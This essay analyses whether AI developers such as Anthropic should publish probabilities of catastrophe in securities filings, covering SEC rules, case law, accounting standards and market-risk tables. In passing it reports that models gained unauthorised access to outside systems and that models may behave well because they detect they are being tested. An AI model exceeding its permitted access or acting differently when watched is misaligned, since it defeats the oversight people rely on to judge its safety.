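The SEC could ask for more without writing a new rule. Its staff review each prospectus and send the company questions, and Jia thought they should use this process to establish what is material for AI companies. The SEC usually publishes the letters at least 20 business days after a review ends, so those on Anthropic's prospectus might appear from mid-December 2026. They would show whether the staff asked how likely a catastrophe was.

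New rules are more likely to shorten risk factors than to add numbers to them. In his speech, Atkins floated a shared list of risks that apply to most companies, such as natural disasters and geopolitics, which filings could refer to instead of repeating. He also floated a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, for companies that leave out the effects of publicised events likely to affect most businesses. A developer might argue that a catastrophe caused by a rival's AI was such an event, but it would have a much harder time arguing this about a catastrophe caused by its own models.

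Neither idea had become a formal proposal by the autumn. In May the SEC proposed lighter disclosure for about 81% of public companies, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026), but it based much of this on company size, with a threshold of $2 billion for the largest class. The SEC's next step, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), came out in November and does not list Items 105 or 303 among the rules it would amend. In *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, Hunton expected a broader proposal that might cover risk factors.

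### The case for telling investors, premise by premise

The argument for disclosure is short:

1. A catastrophe involving the company's models would destroy its value.
2. The chance of one is not negligible.
3. Management has views about that chance.
4. So the company should tell investors what those views are.

Past disasters give some reason to doubt the first premise, except for the very worst events. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989 and remained in business until Dow Chemical bought it in 2001. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Boeing is still in business. An AI developer may be more fragile, because a regulator could suspend its main model everywhere on the same day. But an incident that passed California's threshold of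 50 deaths or serious injuries would not necessarily ruin a company worth $1 trillion.

Anthropic conceded the second premise almost word for word when it rated two of four dangers "very low but not negligible" in its February risk report. But a safety team and an investor can mean different things by "negligible". A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing a billion people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, which a safety team should take very seriously. For the owners of a $100 billion company, the same chance of total ruin amounts to an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

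The two premises also have to be about the same event, and in public debate they often aren't. For example, a hypothetical $100 billion company might have a 2% annual chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people and costs it $500 million, and a 0.01% annual chance of one that destroys it. Each risk has an expected annual loss of $10 million. Multiplying the 2% chance of the smaller event by the $100 billion loss from the larger one gives $2 billion, which is 100 times the combined expected loss.

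The third premise is true of individuals. Dario Amodei has given a figure of 25%, and Evan Hubinger one above 10%. Neither is an estimate by the company's board, and both concern AI in general. Under *TSC*, a missing fact matters if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. Both figures are already public, so an investor who has read the newspapers would learn little from seeing Amodei's 25% in a prospectus. An estimate for the company's own models, or the test results behind it, would alter the mix because outsiders don't have that information. Anthropic evidently sees a legal risk in its public warnings, because it says in the prospectus that they "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti pointed out.

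Even if all three premises hold, they support only telling investors about the risk, which Anthropic did. The case for publishing a number needs a further premise, that the number would affect a reasonable investor's decision. It surely would if investors trusted it. Someone deciding whether to invest their retirement savings in a company would want to know whether its management put the annual chance of ruin at 0.01% or 5%.

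Companies could answer that such a figure is too speculative and would confuse people. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Basic*, where some lower courts had reasoned that news of tentative merger talks might mislead investors into thinking a deal was certain. The justices rejected that reasoning because it treated investors like nitwits. But a company can accurately report that merger talks are taking place, whereas panels of experts can disagree a thousandfold about the probability of a catastrophe. The objection is therefore stronger for AI risk than it was for mergers, though it supports publishing a wide range more than publishing nothing. The legal risk of getting the figure wrong is a separate deterrent.

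### Whether runaway AI belongs in a filing at all

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) take the opposing side in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*. They distinguish a story in which a superintelligence escapes human control from one in which companies competing for profit sell harmful or unreliable products, and argue that only the second "belongs in corporate filings". They draw on the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, and infer that its risks are also normal and come from markets. Their example is social media, which began by connecting people and became harmful once companies needed to keep users scrolling.

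*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), recommends that the SEC define material AI incidents, with examples such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that oblige a company to compensate many customers. Companies would report each incident on Form 8-K, which they file within four business days of certain important events. The SEC has required such reports for material cyberattacks since 2023. Companies would also describe every year how they manage AI and which suppliers they depend on.

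The brief shows that voluntary reporting has not produced this information. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. About two-thirds were positive in tone, typically announcing a partnership or good results, and safety rarely came up.

Strauss and O'Reilly's case for ordinary harms is convincing, but it doesn't justify leaving out extreme ones. The brief itself cites the test from *Basic*, which weighs an event's probability against its magnitude and has no exception for events that sound like science fiction. To exclude a runaway AI under that test, they would have to show that its probability is tiny, and they don't estimate it. They assume that AI is a normal technology, which people like Hubinger dispute. Their objection is more convincing as advice about evidence, because a company can document an outage but not a superintelligence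 that doesn't exist yet.

The incident reports would also help forecasters estimate the risk of catastrophe. Strauss and colleagues' examples include "impactful changes to safety guardrails", and a series of such reports would provide the records of near misses that forecasters currently lack.

Others object that extinction is not an investment loss, since no investor would be left to suffer it. This objection bears on materiality as well as valuation. Information is material if it would affect a decision to buy, sell or hold. Extinction would make every share worthless, so the chance of it gives an investor no financial reason to prefer a bakery chain to an AI developer.

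The objection applies only to extinction, which may be a small part of the risk to investors. Suppose a developer has a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out its shareholders' money, and that everyone dies in one-tenth of those cases. Excluding extinction leaves a 0.9% annual chance that the shareholders are alive and poorer. The objection does suggest that p(doom), the figure that gets the most attention, is among the least useful to a shareholder. A reasonable person might also refuse to finance a company with any real chance of killing everyone, for reasons unrelated to returns. Securities lawyers usually assume that investors care about returns, so this motive counts for little in court.

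### Harm to the company and harm to everyone else

This narrow view of what investors care about is called financial materiality. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with impact materiality, under which a company should disclose risks to the people it affects even if those risks never cost the company money. Requiring disclosure under both is called double materiality. European sustainability reporting standards follow this approach, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

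Defenders of financial materiality expect harm to others to cost the company money through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. But mass harm can bankrupt the company, and beyond that point more deaths do not add to its losses. If an accident that killed 10,000 people would already bankrupt the company, a disclosure written for investors would not distinguish it from one that killed 10 million.

The United States is moving further from impact materiality. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposed withdrawing climate disclosure requirements, and Atkins wants every disclosure rule to be based on financial materiality. Some evidence suggests that broader reporting changes companies' behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Saeri and colleagues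 cite research finding that listed companies in Britain cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they were required to report them.

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, would keep the prospectus for investors and add a "Public Risk Statement" for everyone else. The proposal's legal basis is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests with a wider benefit. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort more than results. By default, however, the company has to give that report only to its shareholders, so a public statement would go beyond what the law requires.

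Most of the harms Chakravorti has in mind are already happening. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam. His examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance once and does not mention the loss of skills. Chakravorti wants the statement to explain who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

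A public statement would still be the better place for a probability of mass death. It could state the threshold in deaths without having to address what those deaths would cost shareholders, and investors could read it too. Developers' risk reports already provide some of this information, but not the probabilities.

### What companies have disclosed so far

AI has quickly become a routine subject of risk factors. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. A quarter of all companies listed AI among their risks without mentioning it in the description of their business, which suggests that many copied one another's warnings.

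The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest technology companies. Legal risks came up most, followed by the risk of losing to competitors. The researchers found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities, even though Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were in the sample. The large technology companies tended to attribute social harms to other people's misuse of AI and to say little about their own part in them.

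Allmendinger and colleagues compared the risk warnings in companies' filings with incidents in which AI had caused harm. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases, and for 1,901 of them they could compare the company's filings before and after. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after.

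The share varied widely with the kind of harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as a crash involving driver-assistance software, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Tesla had done so for 93% of its incidents. The gap between the two kinds of harm is roughly what we would expect if companies disclose what is financially material, because the victims of a crash can sue, whereas nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate. The method favored the companies, since a vague warning of the right type counted as disclosure. The study also had no data on what each incident cost, so it can't show whether companies hid expensive risks or correctly left out cheap ones.

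Only 1% of the incidents led a company to publish a revised warning that named the product, technology or harm involved. But the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues looked beyond securities filings to websites, policies and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only two acknowledged that it might be misaligned. The severity experts assigned to a risk had no clear relationship to how many companies mentioned it. Weapons and cyberattacks were the exception among the most severe risks, with 35 of the 100 companies acknowledging them.

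These studies provide little evidence about the companies most concerned with catastrophe, because Anthropic and OpenAI were private when the researchers chose their samples. But they show how unusual Anthropic's warning is. A developer that looked to its listed competitors for guidance would conclude that it could leave out misalignment.

Company size may explain part of the silence. Under *Basic*, courts weigh an event against the whole of a company's activity, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single AI incident is often too small to matter to a company as large as Amazon or Apple. A $10 billion loss would be 10% of the value of a developer worth $100 billion, but only about 0.3% of the value of one worth $3 trillion. The same catastrophe could therefore be material for the smaller company and arguably not for the larger one, even if their models were equally dangerous. If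 each company decided for itself what was material, investors would learn least about the risk from the largest developers. A single fixed threshold of deaths or damage for all developers would avoid this.

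## What a company risks legally by stating a number

American law probably doesn't require a developer to publish a probability of catastrophe, so a developer that published one would take on legal risk by choice. The risk depends largely on where the number appears and is highest in the prospectus for an initial public offering.

### Suing over a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules require or that is needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Buyers can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters, among others. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or that they relied on the statement, as Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion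 Under Section 11* notes. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

Damages are roughly the fall in the share's value from the price the buyer paid or the offer price, whichever is lower. If Anthropic's shares fell from the $83 offer price to $60 and a court held the company liable for a misleading prospectus, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion for all 1.127 billion shares in the offering. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall.

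When the number is a probability of catastrophe, that last argument could determine almost all of the damages. Suppose a company worth $100 billion published 0.1% for the coming year when its evidence supported 1%, and a catastrophe then halved its value. Publishing 1% would have raised the expected loss for that year from $50 million to $500 million, so the company would argue that the misstatement had inflated its share price by less than half a percent. Investors would reply that the understated risk came true, and claim the whole $50 billion.

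### When an estimate misleads

A catastrophe would not prove that a published probability of 0.3% was wrong, since events with a 0.3% chance sometimes happen. A court would therefore probably treat the figure as an opinion. The leading case on opinions in a prospectus is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued it.

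The justices held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact because it turns out to be wrong. But they left three ways for an opinion to create liability, which would apply to a probability roughly as follows:

1. The company doesn't believe it. It publishes 0.1%, but the executives who approved the figure think the probability is 3%.
2. The sentence contains a false fact. The company writes that it estimates 0.1% "because outside testers could not get round our safeguards", when some of them had.
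3. The company omits facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The 0.1% came from a short conversation between two managers, or contradicts the company's own expert panel.

Under the first route, the Court said, a speaker who disbelieves an opinion that happens to be correct is not liable. Nobody can establish the correct probability of a catastrophe, so a judge would have to decide what makes a stated probability wrong. The judge would most likely compare it with the evidence the company had at the time.

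The third route is the most dangerous for an honest company. Investors expect more investigation behind a precise opinion. The justices illustrated this by contrasting a chief executive who says he believes the warehouse holds 1.3 million televisions with one who says he believes it holds enough to meet demand. By the same reasoning, investors would expect more work behind "0.31%" than behind "probably below 1%". A company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with only part of the ruling, doubted that this was practical and asked whether companies would have to write "In my highly tentative estimation?" But a company stating a probability can do this fairly easily by publishing the range, the size of the panel and the method of combining its answers.

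Omnicare also warned that such a rule would lead companies to keep their opinions to themselves. The justices were not worried, because sellers have strong economic reasons to promote what they sell. That reasoning holds for good news, but publishing a probability of mass death rarely helps a company sell shares, so Omnicare's warning has more force here than it did in a case about drug contracts.

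### Protection that begins after the first sale

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that protects companies from some private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* protects a company in either of two cases. The first is that the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the outcome differ from the statement. The second is that the investor can't prove that the executive who approved the statement knew it was false or misleading.

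Congress limited this protection to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The Anthropic prospectus was for an initial public offering, so a probability in it would have had no statutory protection. A parallel section, for suits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, has the same exclusion. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Amanda Rose argued that in practice the exclusion prevents nearly all public management projections in such offerings, which harms investors. The SEC can change the exclusion by rule.

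A company selling shares for the first time still has some defences, though they are weaker. An older SEC rule protects certain projections that a company makes in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Courts also apply the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which sufficiently specific warnings can defeat a claim that a forecast misled investors. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes the doctrine as an important defence when the other protections are unavailable, though the exact standard varies between appeals courts.

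The statutory safe harbor for forward-looking statements could cover Anthropic's first annual report, due in early 2027. But Congress defined those statements mainly as financial projections, management's plans, and the assumptions behind them. A bare "0.3% chance that our models contribute to 1,000 deaths" doesn't clearly fit that definition, whereas a table of projected earnings does, and a probability used to calculate the table would be one of its assumptions. A company therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to publish the probability with the table.

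| Where the probability appears | What investors must prove about intent | Statutory safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus for a first share sale | Nothing | No |
| Later annual report | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | Yes, if the figure fits the definition |
| Notes to the financial statements | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | No |

The last two rows apply to a suit under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. If the company later sold more shares using a prospectus that incorporated the annual report, Section 11 would apply to that report too. The safe harbor doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case, and it doesn't cover past test results printed beside the estimate, because those aren't forecasts.

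California's SB 53 separately forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements that are reasonable and in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far less than a shareholder claim could cost.

### The company publishes 0.1% and a researcher says 10%

If a developer publishes a 0.1% probability of catastrophe for the coming year and one of its senior researchers publicly says 10%, the two figures may not conflict, because they may cover different periods and different sets of companies. Evan Hubinger's figure, for example, was for AI in general over a decade. In the earlier example, 10% over a decade for the whole industry became 0.31% for one company in the first year, or 0.03% if most of the danger came later. The company would be wise to print such a conversion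 next to its estimate, because a plaintiff's lawyer could otherwise present the two numbers as a contradiction.

If both figures do refer to the same event, the closest guide is another example from the U.S. Supreme Court, in which a company that believes its conduct is lawful need not disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. Investors don't expect every fact a company knows to support its opinion. But the justices also told the lower court to consider the status and expertise of the lawyer who had warned Omnicare, so a warning from the head of a safety team would probably count for more than a junior lawyer's doubts. Leaving out one dissenter on a panel of 20 would probably not make the 0.1% misleading, but leaving out that 12 of the 20 had said 1% or more probably would.

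The researcher's public statement helps the company a little, because investors can already take it into account, but not if other facts undermine the estimate. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's planned prospectus cited models' awareness of monitoring as one reason their safety is hard to assess. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, the result is falsely reassuring. A 0.1% estimate that relied on such tests without disclosing this problem would be open to challenge even if every researcher agreed with it.

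### The company publishes nothing and has an internal estimate

If the board has an internal estimate of 3%, keeping it private is legally much safer than publishing it. The Supreme Court said in *Omnicare* that Section 11's omissions clause "is not a general disclosure requirement". In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), it held that pure silence cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Investors suing under that part must identify a published statement that the omission makes misleading.

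An AI developer has usually made many statements about risk that could mislead investors if it withholds its own estimate. If it had called the risk "very low" while its board's estimate was 3%, investors could argue that the words implied something far smaller. Attributing a concern to other people could also mislead. Nolan quoted Anthropic's acknowledgement that worries about existential risk exist even "within our organization". If a company wrote this while its management shared the worry and had put a number on it, a reader might wrongly conclude that only some employees were concerned. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic played down the danger would matter in court only if investors could identify a false impression of this kind, not just a mild tone.

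These rules give a company a reason never to make an estimate, since its other statements can't conflict with a number it never produced. But Delaware law, which governs Anthropic's board, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. After the two 737 Max crashes, a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to pursue claims that Boeing's directors had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A board doesn't need a probability to meet this duty, but it would risk breaching the duty if it avoided studying catastrophic risk so that there would be no damaging records.

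### The company warns about something that has already happened

In spring 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, discovered that a bug in its Google+ social network had exposed private profile data to third parties since 2015. An internal memo warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators immediately, and managers decided to conceal the bug. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, which included the possibility of security breaches, had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October, and the shares fell.

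*Triggers and Risks* (Terrell, 2025) describes an investor lawsuit against Alphabet. A trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that a company's warnings about the future need not mention a problem it has already fixed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision. It held that a warning about what "could" or "may" occur can mislead if the company knows that it already has. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

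The same court reached a similar conclusion about Facebook in 2023. Press reports in 2015 had revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had acquired data on more than 30 million Facebook users, but Facebook's annual report for 2016 described misuse of data as a risk without mentioning the episode. Facebook asked the Supreme Court whether a company must disclose a past event that poses no known threat of further harm to the business. The justices heard the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without answering the question.

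A dismissal of this kind sets no precedent, and the Sixth Circuit has reasoned that investors are unlikely to infer anything about a company's present state from a warning about future harm. Terrell therefore goes too far in suggesting that the Ninth Circuit's approach is now presumably the law of the whole country. Still, the Ninth Circuit matters most for a developer based in San Francisco. Both decisions came before any trial, so they established only that the investors' claims could proceed.

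Anthropic largely avoids Alphabet's mistake in its prospectus. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and that bad actors "have already conducted" major cyberattacks with AI's help. One passage that Ortutay quoted is more hypothetical, describing harm to the company "if our model guardrails or safeguards fail". Anthropic admitted elsewhere in the filing that people had got round them, and courts read the whole document, though the passage alone might suggest that they hadn't yet failed. The *Form S-1 Interactive Drafting Guide* from Cooley, one of the law firms on OpenAI's listing, advises companies to disclose actual cybersecurity and privacy incidents specifically.

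A published probability would make this problem harder to manage. Suppose that in March a company publishes a 0.1% probability of a cyberattack that does at least $1 billion of damage. In May, criminals use its model in an attack that does $800 million of damage. The safe harbor does not require the company to update the March figure. But if the company says in its August report that the risk has not materially changed, it is making a new statement, much like Alphabet's. The company should date every estimate and list the serious incidents since the previous estimate.

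### Why the accounts would show zero

Leaving the risk to a company's accountants might not avoid these questions, because ASC 450, the American standard on uncertain losses, and IAS 37, its international counterpart, both base the accounting treatment on how likely the loss is.

| Likelihood | ASC 450 | IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Record the loss if the company can reasonably estimate it | Record it if the company can reliably estimate it |
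| Less likely, but not remote | Disclose it in the notes | Disclose it in the notes |
| Remote | Generally nothing | Generally nothing |

"Probable" means more likely than not under IAS 37, the international standard. Under ASC 450, the American standard, it means likely, which accountants usually take to be well above 50%. A lawsuit that a company has a 60% chance of losing might therefore reduce its profits under IAS 37 but appear only in the notes to its accounts under ASC 450.

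A 0.3% annual chance of catastrophe is remote, but it stays out of the accounts mainly because the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. Under ASC 450, a company records a loss only if an asset had probably lost value, or the company had probably incurred a liability, by the date of the accounts. The standard gives fires and explosions as examples of random events for which a company records nothing in advance, even if it is uninsured. Even a 90% chance of catastrophe next year would therefore produce no recorded loss on 31 December. ASC 450 neither requires companies to disclose uninsured risks nor discourages them from doing so.

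IAS 37 more explicitly requires both a recorded provision and a disclosed contingent liability to involve an obligation, or a possible obligation, that arises from a past event. It also forbids provisions for future operating losses. If a catastrophe would cost $15 billion, a 0.3% chance of it means an expected loss of $45 million, but neither standard allows the company to record that sum.

Once a disaster has happened, accounting rules can require a company to record a figure for what it expects to pay. Suppose a model contributes to a disaster in November, and by year-end the company expects to pay victims between $2 billion and $6 billion, with no amount in that range more likely than another. Under ASC 450 it would record $2 billion and disclose that it might owe up to $4 billion more. Under IAS 37 it would record the midpoint, $4 billion.

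A theft of model weights falls between the two situations, because the theft has already happened but the thieves may not have harmed anyone yet. Under ASC 450, when nobody has made a claim, the company has to disclose the possible liability only if it thinks a claim is probable and there is a reasonable possibility of losing. The company could conclude in good faith that the theft does not yet meet that test.

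### The figure in front of a jury

People injured in a catastrophe could also use the number. In a negligence case, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. A published probability is good evidence that the company foresaw the harm, and courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it.

A published probability could also help show that the company was careless. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. If a company publishes a 0.3% annual chance of a catastrophe doing $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $30 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk is then worth $15 million a year. If the safeguard costs $5 million and the company didn't buy it, the victims' lawyers can make most of their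 argument from the company's own figures.

Keeping such figures private gives a company little protection, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated what deaths in fuel fires were costing the company. He multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 each and divided by 41 million vehicles, which gave about $2.40 per vehicle. General Motors never published the memo, but lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu showed it to a jury in 1999. The jury awarded $4.9 billion, which a judge cut to about $1.2 billion.

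A company that stays silent about a risk still knows about it, and AI developers have less to gain from silence than General Motors did. Their executives have already talked publicly about catastrophe, so a jury would have little trouble finding that they foresaw it. A published estimate would add a number for a specific kind of harm. The company could use the same disclosure to show that it studied the danger and paid for safeguards, which might help against a claim for punitive damages. But it could not argue that it had warned the victims, because they probably never read its annual report.

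Publishing an estimate would add to a company's legal costs mainly after a medium-sized disaster. If an incident did $2 billion of damage, for example, a jury angered by the company's old estimates could make it pay much more. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company with or without the estimates.

### "Judgment day" in a risk factor

*AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (Ervine, 2026), a half-joking post on a securities-law blog, points out that nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone. Ervine also thought it would look strange for a company to tell investors that AI could transform the world for the better without adding that AI could also end it. The post appeared in February, months before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

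A quick search of existing filings turned up much milder language. Companies warned that AI might raise ethical issues or affect society broadly, and described the result as damage to their reputation. Ervine paraphrased this as a warning that shareholders could lose their investment if customers or investors think "our AI might destroy humanity". Ervine hoped the specialist AI companies would find a new way to word this warning.

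A letter from the SEC's staff could push AI developers to disclose more, but news coverage of the AI listings up to early December 2026 does not appear to mention any letter in which the staff asked a developer how likely a catastrophe is.

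## What interest-rate tables and insurers' catastrophe tables disclose

Since 1997, the SEC has required most companies to put numbers on market risk, the risk of losing money when interest rates, exchange rates or prices move. It has no such requirement for catastrophe. Banks usually comply with the market-risk rule, Item 305 of Regulation S-K, by publishing a sensitivity table. Property insurers publish a table of what a hurricane or earthquake of a given rarity would cost them, which is closer to what an AI developer would need.

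### What Item 305 asks for

The rule covers every company that files with the SEC except "smaller reporting companies", broadly those whose publicly held shares are worth less than $250 million. Form S-1 calls for the same information, so it already applies to large AI developers that sell shares. The text of the rule, the SEC's *Quantitative and qualitative disclosures about market risk* (2013), lets a company choose among three forms:

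1. A table of instruments lists the company's investments, debts and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a rate or price), with the cash flows it expects from them in each of the next five years. Readers work out for themselves what a change in rates would do.
2. A sensitivity analysis gives the potential loss in future earnings, cash flows or fair value from one or more hypothetical changes in rates or prices.
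3. Value at risk is the loss that the company will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period.

A sensitivity analysis should use a hypothetical change that is "reasonably possible" within a year and normally at least 10% of the current rate or price. If the interest rate is 4%, that means a change of at least 0.4 percentage points. The US dollar index fell by about 11% in the first half of 2025, so companies that had published the effect of a 10% fall could compare that estimate with their actual results.

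The company does not have to say how likely the change is, but choosing it implies some minimum likelihood, because the change must be "reasonably possible," which in accounting means more than remote. A developer that copied the rule word for word would leave out a catastrophe with a 0.3% annual chance, because accountants would call that remote. To include it, the developer would have to use the table's format without the "reasonably possible" test.

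Item 305 concerns financial instruments and excludes leases, insurance contracts and unconditional purchase commitments. Most of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases probably falls outside it. A company may voluntarily include excluded items, but it should then include all items of the same type. A similar condition for AI incidents would stop a developer from reporting only on its safest models.

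A company that uses either of the two calculated forms must describe its model and assumptions, discuss important limitations, summarise the previous year's figures and explain any large change. If switching methods makes a material difference, it must give the reason and provide comparable figures for both years.

In return, the SEC offers unusually wide legal protection. Congress's safe harbor for forward-looking statements excludes initial public offerings, but the one in Item 305 applies to "all types of issuers and transactions". A company that meets the rule's requirements for its figures also satisfies the safe harbor's requirement for meaningful cautionary statements. A catastrophe table would not qualify, because the protection covers only what Item 305 requires. Still, the SEC has shown it can protect honest estimates in an IPO prospectus when it wants companies to make them.

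### How a bank fills in the table

A bank's interest-rate table shows how its net interest income would change over the next twelve months if rates rose or fell by, say, 100 or 200 basis points (1 or 2 percentage points). Net interest income, a bank's main income, is the interest it earns on loans and investments minus the interest it pays to depositors and lenders.

A hypothetical bank has $60 billion of loans whose rates move immediately with the market, currently at 7%, and $40 billion of loans fixed at 5% for the year. It pays 2.5% on $70 billion of deposits. It assumes it will change its deposit rate by 40% of any move in market rates, except that competition would force it to pass on 50% of a two-point rise.

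| Shift in rates (illustration) | Interest earned | Interest paid | Net interest income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +200 basis points | $7.40 billion | $2.45 billion | $4.95 billion | +11% |
| +100 basis points | $6.80 billion | $2.03 billion | $4.77 billion | +7% |
| No change | $6.20 billion | $1.75 billion | $4.45 billion | |
| −100 basis points | $5.60 billion | $1.47 billion | $4.13 billion | −7% |
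| −200 basis points | $5.00 billion | $1.19 billion | $3.81 billion | −14% |

In the +100 row, the bank earns an extra 1% on $60 billion, or $600 million. It pays an extra 0.4% on $70 billion, or $280 million. The difference of $320 million is 7% of the $4.45 billion it would otherwise earn. A real bank makes the same calculation for thousands of loans and deposits, each with its own date for changing rates, and also has to guess how many borrowers would repay early.

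The contracts determine how much the loans would earn, but the 40% is a forecast of how customers and competitors would behave. If the bank had to pass on 60% of a one-point rise, its gain would fall from $320 million to $180 million.

A change in interest rates can also reduce a bank's value by much more than it reduces one year's income, so the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, looks at both. Its *Interest Rate Risk Statistics Spring 2026* (2026) reports projected changes in twelve-month net interest income and in the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. It applies the same interest-rate shifts to every bank, from −200 to +400 basis points, and also reports the limits banks set for themselves.

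Silicon Valley Bank had invested deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as rates rose in 2022. When the bank breached its own limit on economic value, its managers responded by assuming that depositors would leave their money in for longer, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's collapse. The measured risk fell, though the bank still owned the same bonds. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed. An AI developer could similarly lower its measured risk by assuming that customers would return quickly after a disaster.

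The figures in the invented bank's table would be the same whether a two-point rise had a 1% or a 30% chance. A developer could likewise publish what it would lose if, for example, a government suspended its main model for 90 days, without publishing the probability of a catastrophe. This would avoid most of the arguments about expert panels and pooling rules, and it would still be new information, because outsiders don't know the terms of the developer's contracts with customers and suppliers.

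Value at risk, the third form, does need probabilities. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $50 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. The figure doesn't show how much more. Under Item 305, the confidence level should normally be at least 95%. The company must also publish some history with the figure, such as how often its actual losses exceeded it.

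### What a hurricane would cost an insurer

Property insurers call a similar figure the probable maximum loss. They usually state its rarity as a return period. A loss with a 100-year return period has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year, and two such losses can happen in consecutive years.

AXIS Capital's *Annual Report 2025* contains a table of losses for the insurer's four main disaster zones as of 1 January 2026. The losses are in dollars, before tax and after reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. The percentages here express the losses as a share of AXIS Capital's average shareholders' equity in 2025, which was about $5.66 billion, judging by its reported profit of $979 million and return on equity of 17.3%.

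| Single event | 1 year in 100 | Share of equity | 1 year in 250 | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane, US Southeast | $225 million | 4.0% | $365 million | 6.4% |
| Hurricane, US Mid-Atlantic | $124 million | 2.2% | $158 million | 2.8% |
| Hurricane, Gulf of Mexico | $178 million | 3.1% | $204 million | 3.6% |
| Earthquake, California | $190 million | 3.4% | $227 million | 4.0% |

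The first row of AXIS Capital's table shows a 1% chance that a Southeast hurricane will cost the company more than $225 million in the year. AXIS also states that, at the 100-year level, it will not expose more than 10% of its common equity to a single event in one zone. Together, the table and this limit show shareholders how much risk the company's managers have decided to take, which a warning that hurricanes "could adversely affect" the business would not.

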